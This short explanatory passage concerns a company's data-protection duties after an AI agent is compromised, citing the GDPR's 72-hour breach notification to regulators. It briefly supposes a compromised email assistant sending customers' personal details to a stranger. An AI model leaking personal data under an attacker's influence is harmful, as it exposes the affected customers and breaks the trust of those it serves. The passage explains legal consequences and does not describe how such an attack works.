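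When an agent is compromised, the company's most urgent legal duty often comes from ordinary data protection law. If an email assistant sends customers' personal details to a stranger, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally requires the company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deadline doesn't depend on how sophisticated the attack was.
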